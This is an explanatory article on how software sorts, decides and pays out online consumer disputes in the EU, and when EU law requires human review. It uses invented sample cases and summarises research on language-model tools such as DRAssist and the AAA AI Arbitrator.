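# When automated decisions in online consumer dispute resolution need human review

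## Online consumer disputes and what a review threshold is

Online dispute resolution (ODR) settles disputes out of court through online tools, with or without a neutral person such as a mediator or arbitrator. It developed alongside e-commerce in the 1990s, when buyers and sellers began to have cross-border disputes over sums too small to justify a lawsuit. eBay started work on an ODR system in 1999, and by 2010 it was handling about sixty million claims a year. People cannot read every claim at that volume, so software does much of the processing.

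Software may now sort a complaint, suggest a sum or refuse a refund outright. An automated settlement step is any point between complaint and outcome at which software, rather than a person, sorts, proposes or decides. Many of these steps are harmless, but some cost a consumer or a trader money, and then it matters whether and when a person must review the result. EU law addresses this question in its consumer redress rules, its data protection law and the AI Act, which differ on when review is required.

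### Where a complaint can go

Most complaints start with the seller, or with the marketplace that hosted the sale. The company writes the rules of its complaint system, hires the staff and chooses the software. When the complaint is about the company itself, it is judging a dispute in which it is a party. The European Union (2013) excluded traders' own complaint systems, and direct negotiation between consumer and trader, from Directive 2013/11/EU, its law on alternative dispute resolution (ADR), so the directive's guarantees of independence do not cover them. A marketplace that settles disputes between its buyers and sellers is a little less directly involved than the seller, but it still lacks the official approval that would make it an ADR entity.

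A trader's refusal does not bind the consumer, who can take the complaint elsewhere, but in practice it may still end the dispute. Someone with €25 at stake may well give up, and a marketplace that handles the payments can keep the money or send it back.

An alternative dispute resolution (ADR) entity is a standing body that settles disputes between consumers and traders out of court and that a national authority has approved and listed. The European Commission's *List of Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) bodies* includes only those that national authorities have found to meet the directive's standards of quality, impartiality and fairness. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some mediate, some arbitrate and some work as ombudsman services, with public or private funding. Consumers pay nothing or a small fee, and the result is normally due within 90 days of the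 entity receiving the complete file.

The independence of a dispute resolution body depends on rules about the people in charge. They must serve long enough to be secure in the post, take no instructions from either side, disclose conflicts of interest and receive pay that does not depend on who wins. The European Union allowed countries to approve a body whose decision-makers are paid only by the trader, provided that they belong to, or are nominated by, a panel with equal numbers from the trader and from consumer organisations. These decision-makers must also hold office for at least three years and promise not to work for the trader for three years afterwards.

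Whether an ADR outcome is binding depends on the procedure and the country. Some entities only propose a solution, which either side may reject. Before anyone agrees, the entity must explain that a court might decide differently and allow time for reflection. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority, for example, can try to broker a deal but cannot order a shop to pay a refund, according to *E-shop vám nevrátil peníze?* (2026) on the Czech personal finance site Měšec.cz. Other entities impose a solution, which binds the parties only if they knew beforehand that it would and specifically accepted this, although national law may bind the trader without the trader's consent. In some schemes, a proposal binds the trader as soon as the consumer accepts it.

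The parties can, in principle, still go to court. If a consumer agreed to ADR before any dispute arose, for example by ticking a box at checkout, the agreement does not bind them if it would prevent them from suing. When a procedure with a non-binding outcome fails, either party can still sue, and time limits for suing must not run out while the procedure is under way.

A court is independent of both parties, and its decisions bind them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adds that a court has a basis in law, follows a procedure prescribed by law, and has full jurisdiction over the case. Courts have moved online too. *Online dispute resolution mechanisms in civil and administrative court proceedings* (2021), a set of non-binding Council of Europe guidelines, includes the examples of a fully electronic procedure for payment orders in Poland and an online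 platform for certain small claims in Ireland. The guidelines use the term ODR for this court technology, which can confuse readers because EU consumer law has reserved the term for procedures outside the courts.

### The EU's own platform and its replacement

From 2016 to 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, ran an online dispute resolution (ODR) platform under *Regulation (EU) No 524/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). The platform routed consumers' complaints but did not decide them. When a consumer submitted a completed complaint form, the platform forwarded it to the trader in an official EU language of the trader's choice, together with information about suitable alternative dispute resolution (ADR) entities. The trader had ten days to say whether it would use one, and the consumer then had ten days to agree on an entity. Once they agreed, the platform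 automatically sent the complaint to that entity. If they had not agreed within 30 days of the complaint's submission, the complaint lapsed.

The platform used automation only to route complaints. It did not weigh evidence or propose outcomes, and the ADR entity that received a complaint did not have to conduct the case on the platform.

The platform's weak point was that it needed the trader's consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which closed the platform, reports that two to three million people visited it each year, but only a minority complained, and traders replied positively to just 2% of the complaints. That left about 200 cases a year across the Union, which implies roughly 10,000 complaints. When the Commission asked for evidence in 2022, only 5% of the consumers who responded had used the platform, and most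 respondents wanted it either much improved or discontinued. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July 2025, the Commission's deadline for deleting the case data.

To fill the gap, *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which amends the 2013 directive, gave the Commission until 20 April 2026 to build a new digital tool, now running as the Consumer Redress Portal. In a letter that Estonia's consumer protection authority registered on 21 April 2026, the European Commission (2026) told ADR practitioners that the portal was already open to everyone in a soft launch. It invited comments until 22 May and asked recipients to hold off publicising the portal for now. The public launch followed on 18 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils consumer tools to track prices and resolve disputes* (2026).

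The portal does less than the old platform did. Its Solution Finder questionnaire shows consumers which remedies are open to them, and its directory lists more than 400 ADR entities, with links to their complaint forms where these exist. It also offers ADR entities machine translation. It does not contact the trader or forward the complaint, so consumers approach the ADR entity directly, and the entity has to deal with traders who do not respond. Under the 2025 directive, an entity that takes up a complaint must invite the trader to take part, and the trader must normally answer within 20 working days. Member states must apply these rules from 20 September 2028. If the trader does not answer, the entity may treat this as a refusal and close the case.

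The real decisions, then, happen inside companies, ADR entities and courts, and any duty to involve a person has to apply there.

### The review threshold

A review threshold is the condition under which an organisation must have a person decide or re-examine a case. The condition may come from a statute or the organisation's own rules.

The strictest form of review is human approval, where a person must decide or sign off before the outcome takes effect, though software may do all the reading and drafting. Under review on request, a person re-examines an outcome only if a party asks. With no review, the software's answer is the organisation's final decision, and a party who disagrees has to look for another body or go to court.

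Human approval and review on request differ largely in who has to act. In an invented example, a shop's software closes 1,000 refund claims in a month and wrongly refuses 60 of them. With human approval, an employee sees all 60 before the customers do, but also has to read the other 940 files and may still miss the mistakes. With review on request, if one wronged customer in ten objects, the employee sees only six of the 60. The other 54 mistakes stand, and the shop may never learn of them. Review on request also happens later, so the money may have moved or the account may have closed by the time a party asks for it, unless the rules suspend the outcome in the meantime.

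One possible trigger for the duty of human review is the kind of step being automated. The European Union's 2025 directive takes this approach, giving parties a right to human review of an ADR outcome where automated means play a part in the decision-making. Its preamble counts as decision-making any action that influences whether the ADR entity takes on the dispute or how the dispute ends, but excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. The right therefore applies when a program rejects a complaint as frivolous, even though the rejection doesn't settle who was right, but not when a program confirms receipt of a complaint.

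A threshold can also depend on how automated the decision is. Where national law allows purely automated court decisions, the Council of Europe recommends that a judge be able to review them. A ruling that a judge wrote with a program's help is not purely automated, however heavily the judge relied on the program. This kind of threshold is simple to state but fairly easy to get around, since one click by an employee can turn an automated decision into an assisted one, at least on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, combines a test of automation with a test of how seriously the decision affects the person.

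A review threshold can also depend on stakes alone, usually measured as a sum of money. The 2013 directive lets countries allow ADR entities to refuse claims below or above a fixed amount, as long as the amount does not significantly impair consumers' access. That limit controls entry to the procedure rather than human review, but a marketplace could use a similar limit and send every claim above €500 to its staff. Money is a rough measure of stakes, though, because a loss of €25 hurts some people more than a loss of €900 hurts others, and it is hard to put a monetary value on losing an account.

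Finally, a party's request may be enough to require human review, or it may count only when other conditions are met. Under the 2025 directive, human review is required only if automated means were used in the decision-making and a party asks for it. This right is of little use to people who do not know that software handled their case. That is presumably why the directive requires ADR entities to tell the parties in advance, and why the Council of Europe recommends notice whenever a court intends to process a case with the help of AI.

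### Three sample disputes

The following cases are invented, and the choice of threshold matters in each of them.

Ines pays an online shop €25 for a board game. The shop promises delivery by Friday, but the parcel comes the following Wednesday, after the birthday she bought it for. She asks for a refund through the shop's website. Software finds the entry "delivered" in the courier's tracking record and refuses the refund within seconds, without any employee seeing the claim.

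**The faulty laptop.** Tomas buys a laptop from another online shop for €900. The screen fails after five months. The shop says he must have dropped it; he denies this and has photographs of the undamaged casing. He takes the dispute to an ADR entity, whose software compares the file with earlier cases and drafts a proposal that the shop pay him €300. A case handler, who is allowed to change the draft, sends it to both sides unchanged. Nothing in the file shows whether she opened the photographs. Neither side has to accept the proposal.

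Klara, a private individual, sells outgrown children's clothes and some old furniture on a marketplace, which holds her earnings until she withdraws them. Its fraud-detection software closes her account with €2,000 in it. The message she receives mentions suspicious activity but gives no details. She submits the appeal form, and a minute later a second program confirms the closure. The marketplace keeps the money, which she had counted on for rent, for as long as the account stays closed.

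A €500 threshold would require human review of the laptop and account disputes and leave the parcel dispute to the software. A threshold based on full automation would cover the parcel and account disputes, but it would cover the laptop dispute only if forwarding a draft unread counts as no human involvement. If review happens only on request, Ines has the least reason to ask for it, while Klara has already objected and received an automated reply. A threshold that covers every step influencing the outcome would include all three disputes, but it would also return many €25 parcel disputes to the shop's staff.

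## What the software does between complaint and outcome

A complaint may pass through half a dozen automated steps before anyone pays or refuses to pay, though few complaints go through all of them. A shop's refund form may apply one fixed rule, while an ADR entity may use software to sort complaints and draft proposals. The steps need different information and fail in different ways, and at some of them nobody can stop a mistake.

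### Sorting complaints

The first step is triage, which means checking whether the organisation can take the complaint and deciding where it should go. The software reads the form: who is complaining about whom, the date of purchase, the sum, the free text and any attachments. It returns either a label, such as "inadmissible" or "urgent", or the name of a team.

Some of these checks are simple arithmetic. If an ADR entity refuses claims below €50, a program can apply the limit correctly as long as the consumer entered the right amount. Other checks, such as whether a complaint is frivolous, need judgement because they depend on what the consumer meant. A good claim can look frivolous if it is badly explained.

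Ganatra, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) report in *Grahak-Nyay* that consumer complaints in India often fail because of wrong jurisdiction, misrepresentation or unmet legal requirements, often because the person did not understand consumer law. The National Consumer Helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in the financial year 2023–24, and trained staff handled them. The researchers built a chatbot to help consumers before they file. It asks about the problem one question at a time, looks up the four closest entries in a store of questions and answers on Indian consumer law, and helps write the complaint. A language model graded 65 of the chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot scored 4.65 out of 5 for helpfulness but only 3.61 for accuracy. A consumer who gets wrong advice about where to file may still have the complaint rejected.

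Triage can also rank customers by how likely they are to make a formal complaint. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that assists people who resolve disputes, summarises a 2019 study by Wei Yang and colleagues of customers who chatted with an online retailer's service bot. Only 21,000 of a million conversations led to a formal complaint to the authorities. Yang's team trained a neural network to identify those customers from their messages, including the number of emojis and exclamation marks. A company with such a tool could assign its best staff to the customers most likely to complain and leave the rest with the bot, although how likely customers are to complain has little to do with whether they are right.

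Staff can overrule the label, but only if they notice it is wrong. If the software sends a complaint to the wrong team, the team will probably notice. A wrong rejection is harder to catch, because the file closes and there is never an outcome to compare it with.

### Fixed rules and resolution centres

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote in advance, such as refunding the buyer if the courier has recorded no delivery scan ten days after the promised date. The software needs only the order record and tracking data, and it grants or refuses the refund within seconds.

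Ines, whose €25 board game came five days late, lost her case because of a rule of this kind. The shop's program checked whether a delivery scan existed but didn't check its date. A programmer could fix that by making the program compare two dates, but somebody at the shop would first have to decide what a five-day delay is worth.

The advantages of fixed rules are that anyone with access can read them and the same facts always give the same answer. But a mistake in the rule, or in the data behind it, also repeats in every case. If a courier's drivers scan parcels as delivered when leaving the depot, every buyer whose parcel then goes missing will lose for the same reason. The buyer usually can't stop the refusal before it takes effect. Whoever maintains the rule could stop it, but may learn of the problem only from appeals.

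Large marketplaces put such rules inside a resolution centre, modelled on the system that eBay designed with researchers at a dispute resolution centre in Amherst, Massachusetts. The buyer picks a problem from a menu and says what she wants, and the software passes this to the seller with a deadline for replying. If the two agree, the case ends. If they don't, or if the seller doesn't reply, the marketplace decides, through a rule or an employee. Alibaba's marketplace Taobao has experimented with a different last stage, in which people still judge the dispute, but authorised users vote on the best solution instead of marketplace staff deciding.

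Even the menu of complaint types can affect who wins. If it offers "never arrived" and "arrived damaged" but not "arrived late", Ines, whose parcel came late, has to choose a description that the courier's scan will disprove.

### Blind bidding

Blind bidding settles only the amount. Each side types in a figure that the other side never sees, and the software compares the two. The best-known historical example is Cybersettle, a private service that New York City used for claims against the city over sidewalks, personal injuries and vehicles. The city used Cybersettle only when it did not dispute its liability and only the amount was left to settle. This restriction matters because the program takes no evidence and so cannot work out who caused an accident.

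In Tomas's laptop case, for example, the shop might look at his photographs and accept that it owes him something. He and the shop then agree to three rounds. In each round, the shop enters an offer and Tomas enters a demand. Under the overlap rule, the case settles as soon as the offer is at least as high as the demand, and the shop pays the midpoint between them.

| Round | Shop's secret offer | Tomas's secret demand | Result |
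|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | €800 | No deal, €600 apart |
| 2 | €350 | €600 | No deal, €250 apart |
| 3 | €480 | €440 | Deal at (480 + 440) ÷ 2 = €460 |

After the first two rounds, each side learns only that there is no deal yet. In open haggling, Tomas might not dare to go down to €600, because the shop would treat that as his new maximum, but he risks much less here. If all three rounds fail, neither side has seen the other's figures, and both can go to a mediator with their original positions intact.

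The method can fail even when the parties are close. With final figures of €430 and €470, the overlap rule gives no deal, though the parties are only €40 apart. They can guard against this by agreeing in advance to settle whenever the gap is small enough. With a margin of 10% of the demand, €47 here, the case would settle at €450. Tomas would get €20 less than he asked for, a risk he would have accepted when he agreed to the margin.

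The other problem is that both sides have a reason to bluff. Each euro Tomas adds to his demand raises the amount he receives by 50 cents, as long as the two sides still reach a deal. In the third round he could have demanded €480 and received €480, but at €481 he would have received nothing. The shop has the same reason to bid low, so some deals that both would have accepted never happen. A shop that bids on hundreds of claims can also learn roughly how little consumers will accept, while Tomas has only one claim to learn from.

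Nobody reviews the result, and it is hard to see what a reviewer would correct. Under the overlap rule, Tomas cannot get less than the €440 minimum he chose, and the shop cannot pay more than its own maximum of €480. Either of them can stop the process by refusing to change their figure. Klara, by contrast, set no limit on what the marketplace's fraud software could cost her and had no say when it closed her account with €2,000 inside, so she depends on someone else to check the decision.

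Consent does not always protect a claimant, because someone who needs the money by Friday may bid far below what the claim is worth. Having a person check the arithmetic would not fix this.

### Predicting the outcome

Prediction software estimates how a person would decide a dispute, often from the outcomes of similar disputes. It can then turn the estimate into a proposed settlement. In the original version of Tomas's dispute, the shop says that he dropped the laptop, and the ADR entity's software proposes €300. The software might calculate this amount by finding that consumers won a third of similar cases and multiplying €900 by one third.

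This is a reasonable average over many laptops but probably wrong for any particular one. Either the screen failed by itself and Tomas should get much more, or he dropped the laptop and should get nothing. Both sides may still like the proposal because it spares them the risk of losing outright. But unless the software takes the photographs into account, a consumer with good evidence gets the same offer as one with none.

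Marketplaces hold data that makes dispute outcomes easy to predict. Pawar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which David Tsurel and colleagues trained software on eBay disputes, using 937 features such as the item's price, the buyer's tax status and which party escalated first. The software predicted outcomes with high accuracy. Such predictions are useful for planning staffing levels, but a buyer's tax status has no bearing on whether an item arrived broken.

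Pawar and colleagues instead built DRAssist, which uses language models to weigh the arguments without training them on past disputes. They meant it to assist a human decision-maker, not replace one. They tested it on 104 motor insurance disputes from India's national consumer commission and 351 disputes over internet domain names that the World Intellectual Property Organization had resolved in 2021. They excluded insurance disputes with no clear winner, so the test lacked the unclear outcomes that occur in real life. They also excluded domain-name disputes in which the registrant never replied, which probably made the test harder, since the complainant usually wins those by default.

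Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini each turned the written ruling into a structured summary of the agreed facts, the points in dispute, and each side's arguments and demands. GPT-4o-mini then merged the three summaries. The researchers withheld the outcome and asked each model which party was stronger. They tried asking only that question, also asking for a ruling on each demand, and having the model grade every argument as strong or weak before it answered.

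The table compares the most accurate result on each task with a trivial method that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Always the most common answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance: who wins | 66% | 80% |
| Domain names: who wins | 67% | 73% |
| Insurance: each demand | 60% | 63% |
| Domain names: each demand | 58% | 63% |

The 80% came from a majority vote of the three models after they had graded the arguments. Grading first raised Mistral's score on the insurance disputes from 44% to 77%. The results were much weaker for individual demands, where the models did little better than a fixed guess. A settlement has to deal with those demands, so a program that can often predict the winner but not what the winner should get is not ready to propose sums of money.

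All three models also favoured the complainant in the domain-name disputes, and Mistral picked the complainant in all but two. Even the most balanced set-up, which used Llama, recognised only 31% of the cases that the registrant had won (about 36 out of 117), although its overall accuracy was 72%. An ADR entity that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that its software was wrong in most of the cases one side should have won.

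Some errors began in the summaries. In one insurance dispute, the summary listed the other side's argument, that the driver had a valid licence and the insurer knew it, as one of the insurer's. The model correctly judged it a weak argument for the insurer but picked the wrong winner. A person who read only the summary could have made the same mistake.

These scores could be too high or too low. GPT-4o-mini also generated the answer key for the demands from the full rulings, so the scores for demands partly measure agreement with that model. The summaries came from rulings in which a judge had already organized the facts, and a consumer's own file would be messier. But the researchers chose small models because of their budget and hardware. Models in late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how they would perform.

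Companies and their lawyers can already buy predictions of how disputes will be decided. In March the American Arbitration Association (2026), a US non-profit that administers arbitrations, announced a Resolution Simulator for commercial and construction disputes. One party submits its documents and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The other party takes no part, so the software has only one side's account. An overly favourable simulation could lead the party using it to turn down a fair settlement.

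### A decision drafted by a language model

The same association's AI Arbitrator drafts the decision, which in arbitration is called an award. It does not handle consumer complaints about online purchases, but it is a useful example because the association has published the rules, the workflow and a list of faults.

The AI Arbitrator started in November 2025 with construction disputes. Its model was trained on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the system accepted claims of up to $25,000. By December, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page listed commercial as well as construction cases, but still only those with two parties and no witnesses.

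The procedure follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), and the product page and the National Law Review fill in the details:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If it declines, the claimant gets the fee back, and a case with an existing agreement to use the association moves to ordinary arbitration.
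2. The claimant makes a submission, the respondent answers and the claimant may reply, with ten business days for each. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can correct its summaries.
3. The software picks a human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party can object and get a different one.
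4. The software writes a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it for the arbitrator.
5. The software sets out the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, and then analyses them. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

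The parties make their last comments at step four, before the software does any legal analysis. They never see that analysis or the draft. If the software misreads a contract clause at step five, only the arbitrator can catch it. After the award is issued, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

The American Arbitration Association's descriptions of the software's role do not quite match. Under the rules, the parties consent to the software making a "preliminary decision". The product page describes it mainly as a tool for analysis and summaries, with a human always deciding the case. Both descriptions may be accurate if the arbitrator works through the evidence, though whether a signature alone amounts to review is a separate question. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes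 the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any deficiencies. But when Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* appeared, the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft.

The association advertises awards that come 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less than in comparable cases. It gave similar figures in October 2025 and attributed them to early testing. The AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties must agree to use it. The October figures therefore cannot come from completed cases, and the product page does not give the number of cases behind the current figures.

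The time savings are hard to determine. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*, an article by another law firm, reports the association's projection that a typical small case would take 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75. This is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised figure. But if the parties use all the time the rules allow, the response, the three submissions and the award take nine weeks, not counting the time for comments, so a case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

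The fee also shows how different this is from consumer redress. It is a tenth of a $25,000 claim but more than twice the price of Tomas's laptop.

The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list repairs to the platform. Before these repairs, arbitrators could move on to the amounts without completing the required feedback on key issues, and the software could use its analysis of the issues in an award before the analysis was complete. A chatbot that answers questions about the documents could also give the same answer for different documents.

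Other faults remained when the association published the notes. The case overview might wrongly indicate that a claimant had filed no position statement, and an arbitrator who relied on it could believe that the claimant had made no case. The case summary might also fail to appear. The association asked users to report these faults so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information.

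Language models can also invent things. *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes a Californian arbitration between customers and the video game company Valve, which did not involve the AI Arbitrator. A customer who lost asked a federal court to cancel the award, arguing that it cited facts nobody had raised and that the arbitrator must have used AI to write it. Part of his evidence was ChatGPT output agreeing with him, which is weak support, and the court had not ruled when Globes reported the case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has already set aside an award because of over-reliance on AI, and asks how anyone would detect such reliance in a text without glaring errors. A subtle mistake in a well-written draft is probably harder to catch than a citation to an imaginary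 contract.

### Automatic payment

The last step is moving the money. The software uses the outcome and an account number to issue a refund, release a seller's earnings or keep them frozen. A marketplace that controls payments can issue a refund at once by reversing the original transaction. Some blockchain systems can use a smart contract, a program that holds the money and releases it when a person or another program reports the result.

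An ADR entity usually has no such power, because it does not hold the parties' money. Nor does the AI Arbitrator, so a winner whose opponent refuses to pay has to ask a court to enforce the award. This is slow, but it gives several people a chance to notice a mistake before any money moves.

Fast payment helps a buyer with a valid claim, but it also removes the time in which someone might have caught an earlier error. If the software wrongly refunds a buyer, the seller has to recover money that the buyer may already have spent. A short delay before large payments would give staff or the parties a chance to object. For Klara, though, delay is the problem, because the marketplace has her money and keeps it for as long as it does nothing.

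### Where a case can end before anyone reads it

Triage is the first stage where software can in effect decide a case alone. If it rejects a complaint as inadmissible, the consumer gets a standard message, and no case handler has a reason to open the file unless she writes again. Fixed rules go further because they decide who is right, as one did in finding against Ines. If the same company also holds the money, the software carries out the result immediately by paying the money out or keeping it frozen.

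Software may also handle an appeal without a person reviewing it. Klara's appeal went to a second program, and if both programs use the same data, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

Blind bidding also ends without a neutral person reading anything, but the bidders set the limits themselves. A predicted settlement offers less protection. If the software sends Tomas its €300 proposal directly, he can refuse it, but he may well mistake it for an expert's opinion of his evidence, even though nobody has looked at his photographs. If a case handler signs the proposal and forwards it unread, still nobody has reviewed his evidence.

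When software drafts the decision, a person sees the case only after the software has summarised the evidence, picked out the issues and suggested an answer. The arbitrator can still change all three after going back to the exhibits, but will not find out that a position statement was left out by reading only the summary and the draft.

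## The right to human review before EU dispute resolution bodies

From 20 September 2028, Directive (EU) 2025/2647 will let either party to a consumer dispute ask for a person to review the outcome if an ADR entity used software to help decide it. The software only has to influence the decision, regardless of how much money is at stake or how badly the decision hurts anyone. The directive gives much less detail about the review itself than about when a party can ask for one.

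### What Article 5 requires

The European Union put the rule in points (d) and (e) of Article 5(2) of the 2013 directive. An ADR entity that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties so in advance, in a clear and easily accessible way. It must also let them request a review of the outcome by "a natural person from the ADR entity" and tell them that they have this right.

Software can check a complaint as soon as the consumer submits it, so the consumer needs to see the notice on the complaint form or earlier. The trader usually learns of the case later and could get the notice with the invitation to take part.

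The parties have no right to refuse the software. Consumers can submit their complaint on paper, but the entity can scan the letter and run it through the same program. Under Article 9 of the 2013 directive, a consumer can withdraw at any stage from a procedure that ends in a proposed solution. Someone who distrusts the software can therefore leave, though court may be the only remaining option.

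The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes*, a post on the blog of EAPIL, a European association of private international lawyers. Member states have until 20 March 2028 to adopt and publish the necessary national laws, and must apply them from 20 September 2028. Italy, for example, will have to amend the legislative decree that implemented the 2013 directive, according to the law firm Portolano's *ADR in the digital era*.

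The directive sets only a minimum. The lawyer Alexia Kaztaridou points out in *EU modernises consumer dispute resolution* (2025) that member states may give consumers stronger protection. A country could therefore introduce the right to review earlier, set deadlines for reviews or make them automatic. Until national rules apply, an ADR entity whose software drafts proposals must offer the parties this kind of review only if its own rules or another law require it.

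### How the threshold changed

The first draft would have covered far fewer cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) offered a review on request only when the procedure "was carried out by automated means". This most naturally means that software ran the whole procedure. An entity could have avoided the review by having an employee forward the software's draft, as the case handler did with Tomas's €300 proposal. The first draft also did not require advance notice.

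The European Parliament's *Amending the Directive on alternative dispute resolution for consumer disputes* (2024) kept the Commission's trigger for human review but required the reviewer to be independent and impartial. Parliament adopted its position on the whole directive by 605 votes to 7, with 13 abstentions. In the transport committee, Ciarán Cuffe, an Irish Green member, had proposed human review of automated procedures without requiring a request, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Ciarán CUFFE related to 2023/0376(COD)*. The preamble that Parliament adopted kept the words "upon request".

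The biggest change came from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. In August 2024, a compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), extended the right to any procedure in which the ADR entity had used automated means. It added the duty of advance notice and required the reviewer to come from that entity and meet the 2013 directive's standards. It cited the risk of bias and opacity as the reason and noted that the AI Act lists such systems as high-risk.

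In its negotiating mandate of September 2024, the Council of the European Union described the notice as a duty to tell consumers about automated means that were not high-risk. It reasoned that the AI Act already required transparency for high-risk systems, and it wanted the rest to be equally transparent. This link to the AI Act would have complicated the duty, because an entity would have had to classify its software under that Act to work out what it owed the parties under dispute resolution law.

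By June 2025 the negotiators had dropped this distinction. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a note preparing the next round of talks, Parliament had accepted the Council's approach to automated means. Some governments then asked for the notice to cover all automated means used in decision-making, whether or not the AI Act applied to them. The negotiators agreed and deleted the references to the AI Act as unnecessary. Kaztaridou's overview, from October 2025, still describes the notice as limited to tools that are not high-risk, but the adopted directive has no such limit.

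The compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated in July 2025 limited the right to human review to cases where the ADR entity used automated means in the "decision-making process". The August 2024 draft had covered their use anywhere in the procedure. The preamble to the compromise text also excluded administrative and technical tasks. This was probably a practical choice, since almost every ADR entity with an online complaint form uses automated means somewhere in its procedure. The European Parliament endorsed the final version on 16 December 2025.

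### Which automated steps count

Recital 21, in the directive's preamble, distinguishes actions that influence a decision from "purely administrative or technical tasks". Recitals help courts interpret a directive but do not create rights by themselves, so national laws will be clearer if they include this distinction.

Final editing introduced a small ambiguity. The July text referred to decisions on taking up a dispute "or" decisions on its outcome, while the final version has "and". Read very literally, this could mean that an action must influence both kinds of decision. That would exclude software that drafts a decision after an employee has accepted the case, which makes little sense. The older wording supports the more natural reading, that influencing either kind is enough.

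The directive does not define automated means. The August 2024 draft mentioned both AI systems and algorithms, and the negotiators later dropped the AI Act as the test for which systems are covered. A simple fixed rule can therefore trigger the right to human review, just as a language model can.

The table applies the recital to common tasks. No court has had occasion to apply the new rule, so the classifications are interpretations.

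| Task the software performs | Part of decision-making? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms receipt or assigns a case number | No | Administrative |
| Sends an accepted complaint to a team | Probably not | Administrative, unless the team's procedure affects the result |
| Rejects a complaint, or flags it for rejection | Yes | Influences whether the entity takes on the dispute |
| Translates letters and evidence | Doubtful | Technical, but errors can change the result |
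| Summarises documents | Doubtful, often yes | Affects which facts the case handler sees |
| Groups similar complaints | Doubtful | A complaint may share the result of its group |
| Predicts next month's workload | No | Does not affect any particular dispute |
| Predicts the outcome of a dispute | Yes, if the case handler or the parties see it | Influences what they propose or accept |
| Drafts a proposal or decision | Yes | Influences the outcome directly |
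| Compares secret bids and calculates a settlement | Yes | Produces the outcome |

Translation is probably the hardest task to classify. The directive requires the Commission to offer ADR entities free machine translation. If every use of it gave the parties a right to review, most cross-border disputes would qualify, which is a good reason to treat translation as technical. But if a technician's report on Tomas's laptop finds "no sign of impact" and the software leaves out the "no", a case handler who cannot read the original may well decide against him.

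A technical task can still influence the outcome, in which case it is not "purely" technical. On this reading, translating a cover letter would not trigger the right to review, but translating the main piece of evidence might. An entity can hardly sort every document this way in advance, so it is safer to disclose that it uses translation software and grant a review when a party points to a translated passage that mattered to the outcome.

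Summaries of evidence are more likely to count as part of decision-making, because a mistake like the misplaced argument in the DRAssist experiment can mislead a case handler who reads only the summary. Its influence is small if she reads the whole file and uses the summary as a table of contents, but the parties cannot see whether she did so. The entity would therefore do better to treat these summaries as part of decision-making from the start.

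The 2025 directive lets ADR entities bundle cases, for instance after an airline cancels many flights. The entity must inform the consumer, and member states may add conditions, such as the consumer's consent. If software puts an unusual complaint in a bundle of ordinary ones, the consumer may lose for reasons that have nothing to do with her case. The software then seems to influence the outcome, even if a person decides the bundle as a whole.

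The right to human review covers blind bidding but suits it poorly, because a reviewer who changed the price would undo a deal that both sides had accepted.

### A low threshold for both sides

The right applies even when a procedure is only partly automated. Recital 21 refers to automated means that "help" an ADR procedure reach an outcome, so the parties have the right even if a person takes part at every stage. Article 22 GDPR, by contrast, applies only to solely automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Under the ADR rule, Tomas can ask for a review even though the case handler signed his proposal, and nobody has to investigate first how carefully she read the draft.

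The right also has no minimum sum. Someone with €25 at stake has the same right as someone with €20,000, if the ADR entity accepts claims of that size. The party does not have to show hardship, or even a reason to think the software made a mistake.

This makes the rule easy to apply, but reviews cost money. Saidova (2025) warns in *Reforming Consumer Alternative Dispute Resolution in the EU* that human review can be complex and resource-intensive. In its 2023 proposal, the European Commission assumed that an ADR entity spends about €300 on a dispute, while a consumer who wins gains €185 on average. A human review could therefore cost more than the sum in dispute.

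The total number of reviews may still be manageable. The Commission put the number of eligible cases across the EU at about 300,000 a year. Roughly half of these go no further, for example because the trader refuses to take part or the parties settle. If software influenced all of the remaining 150,000 and a party asked for review in one in ten, there would be 15,000 reviews a year. The burden would fall mostly on small entities that had bought software because they lacked staff.

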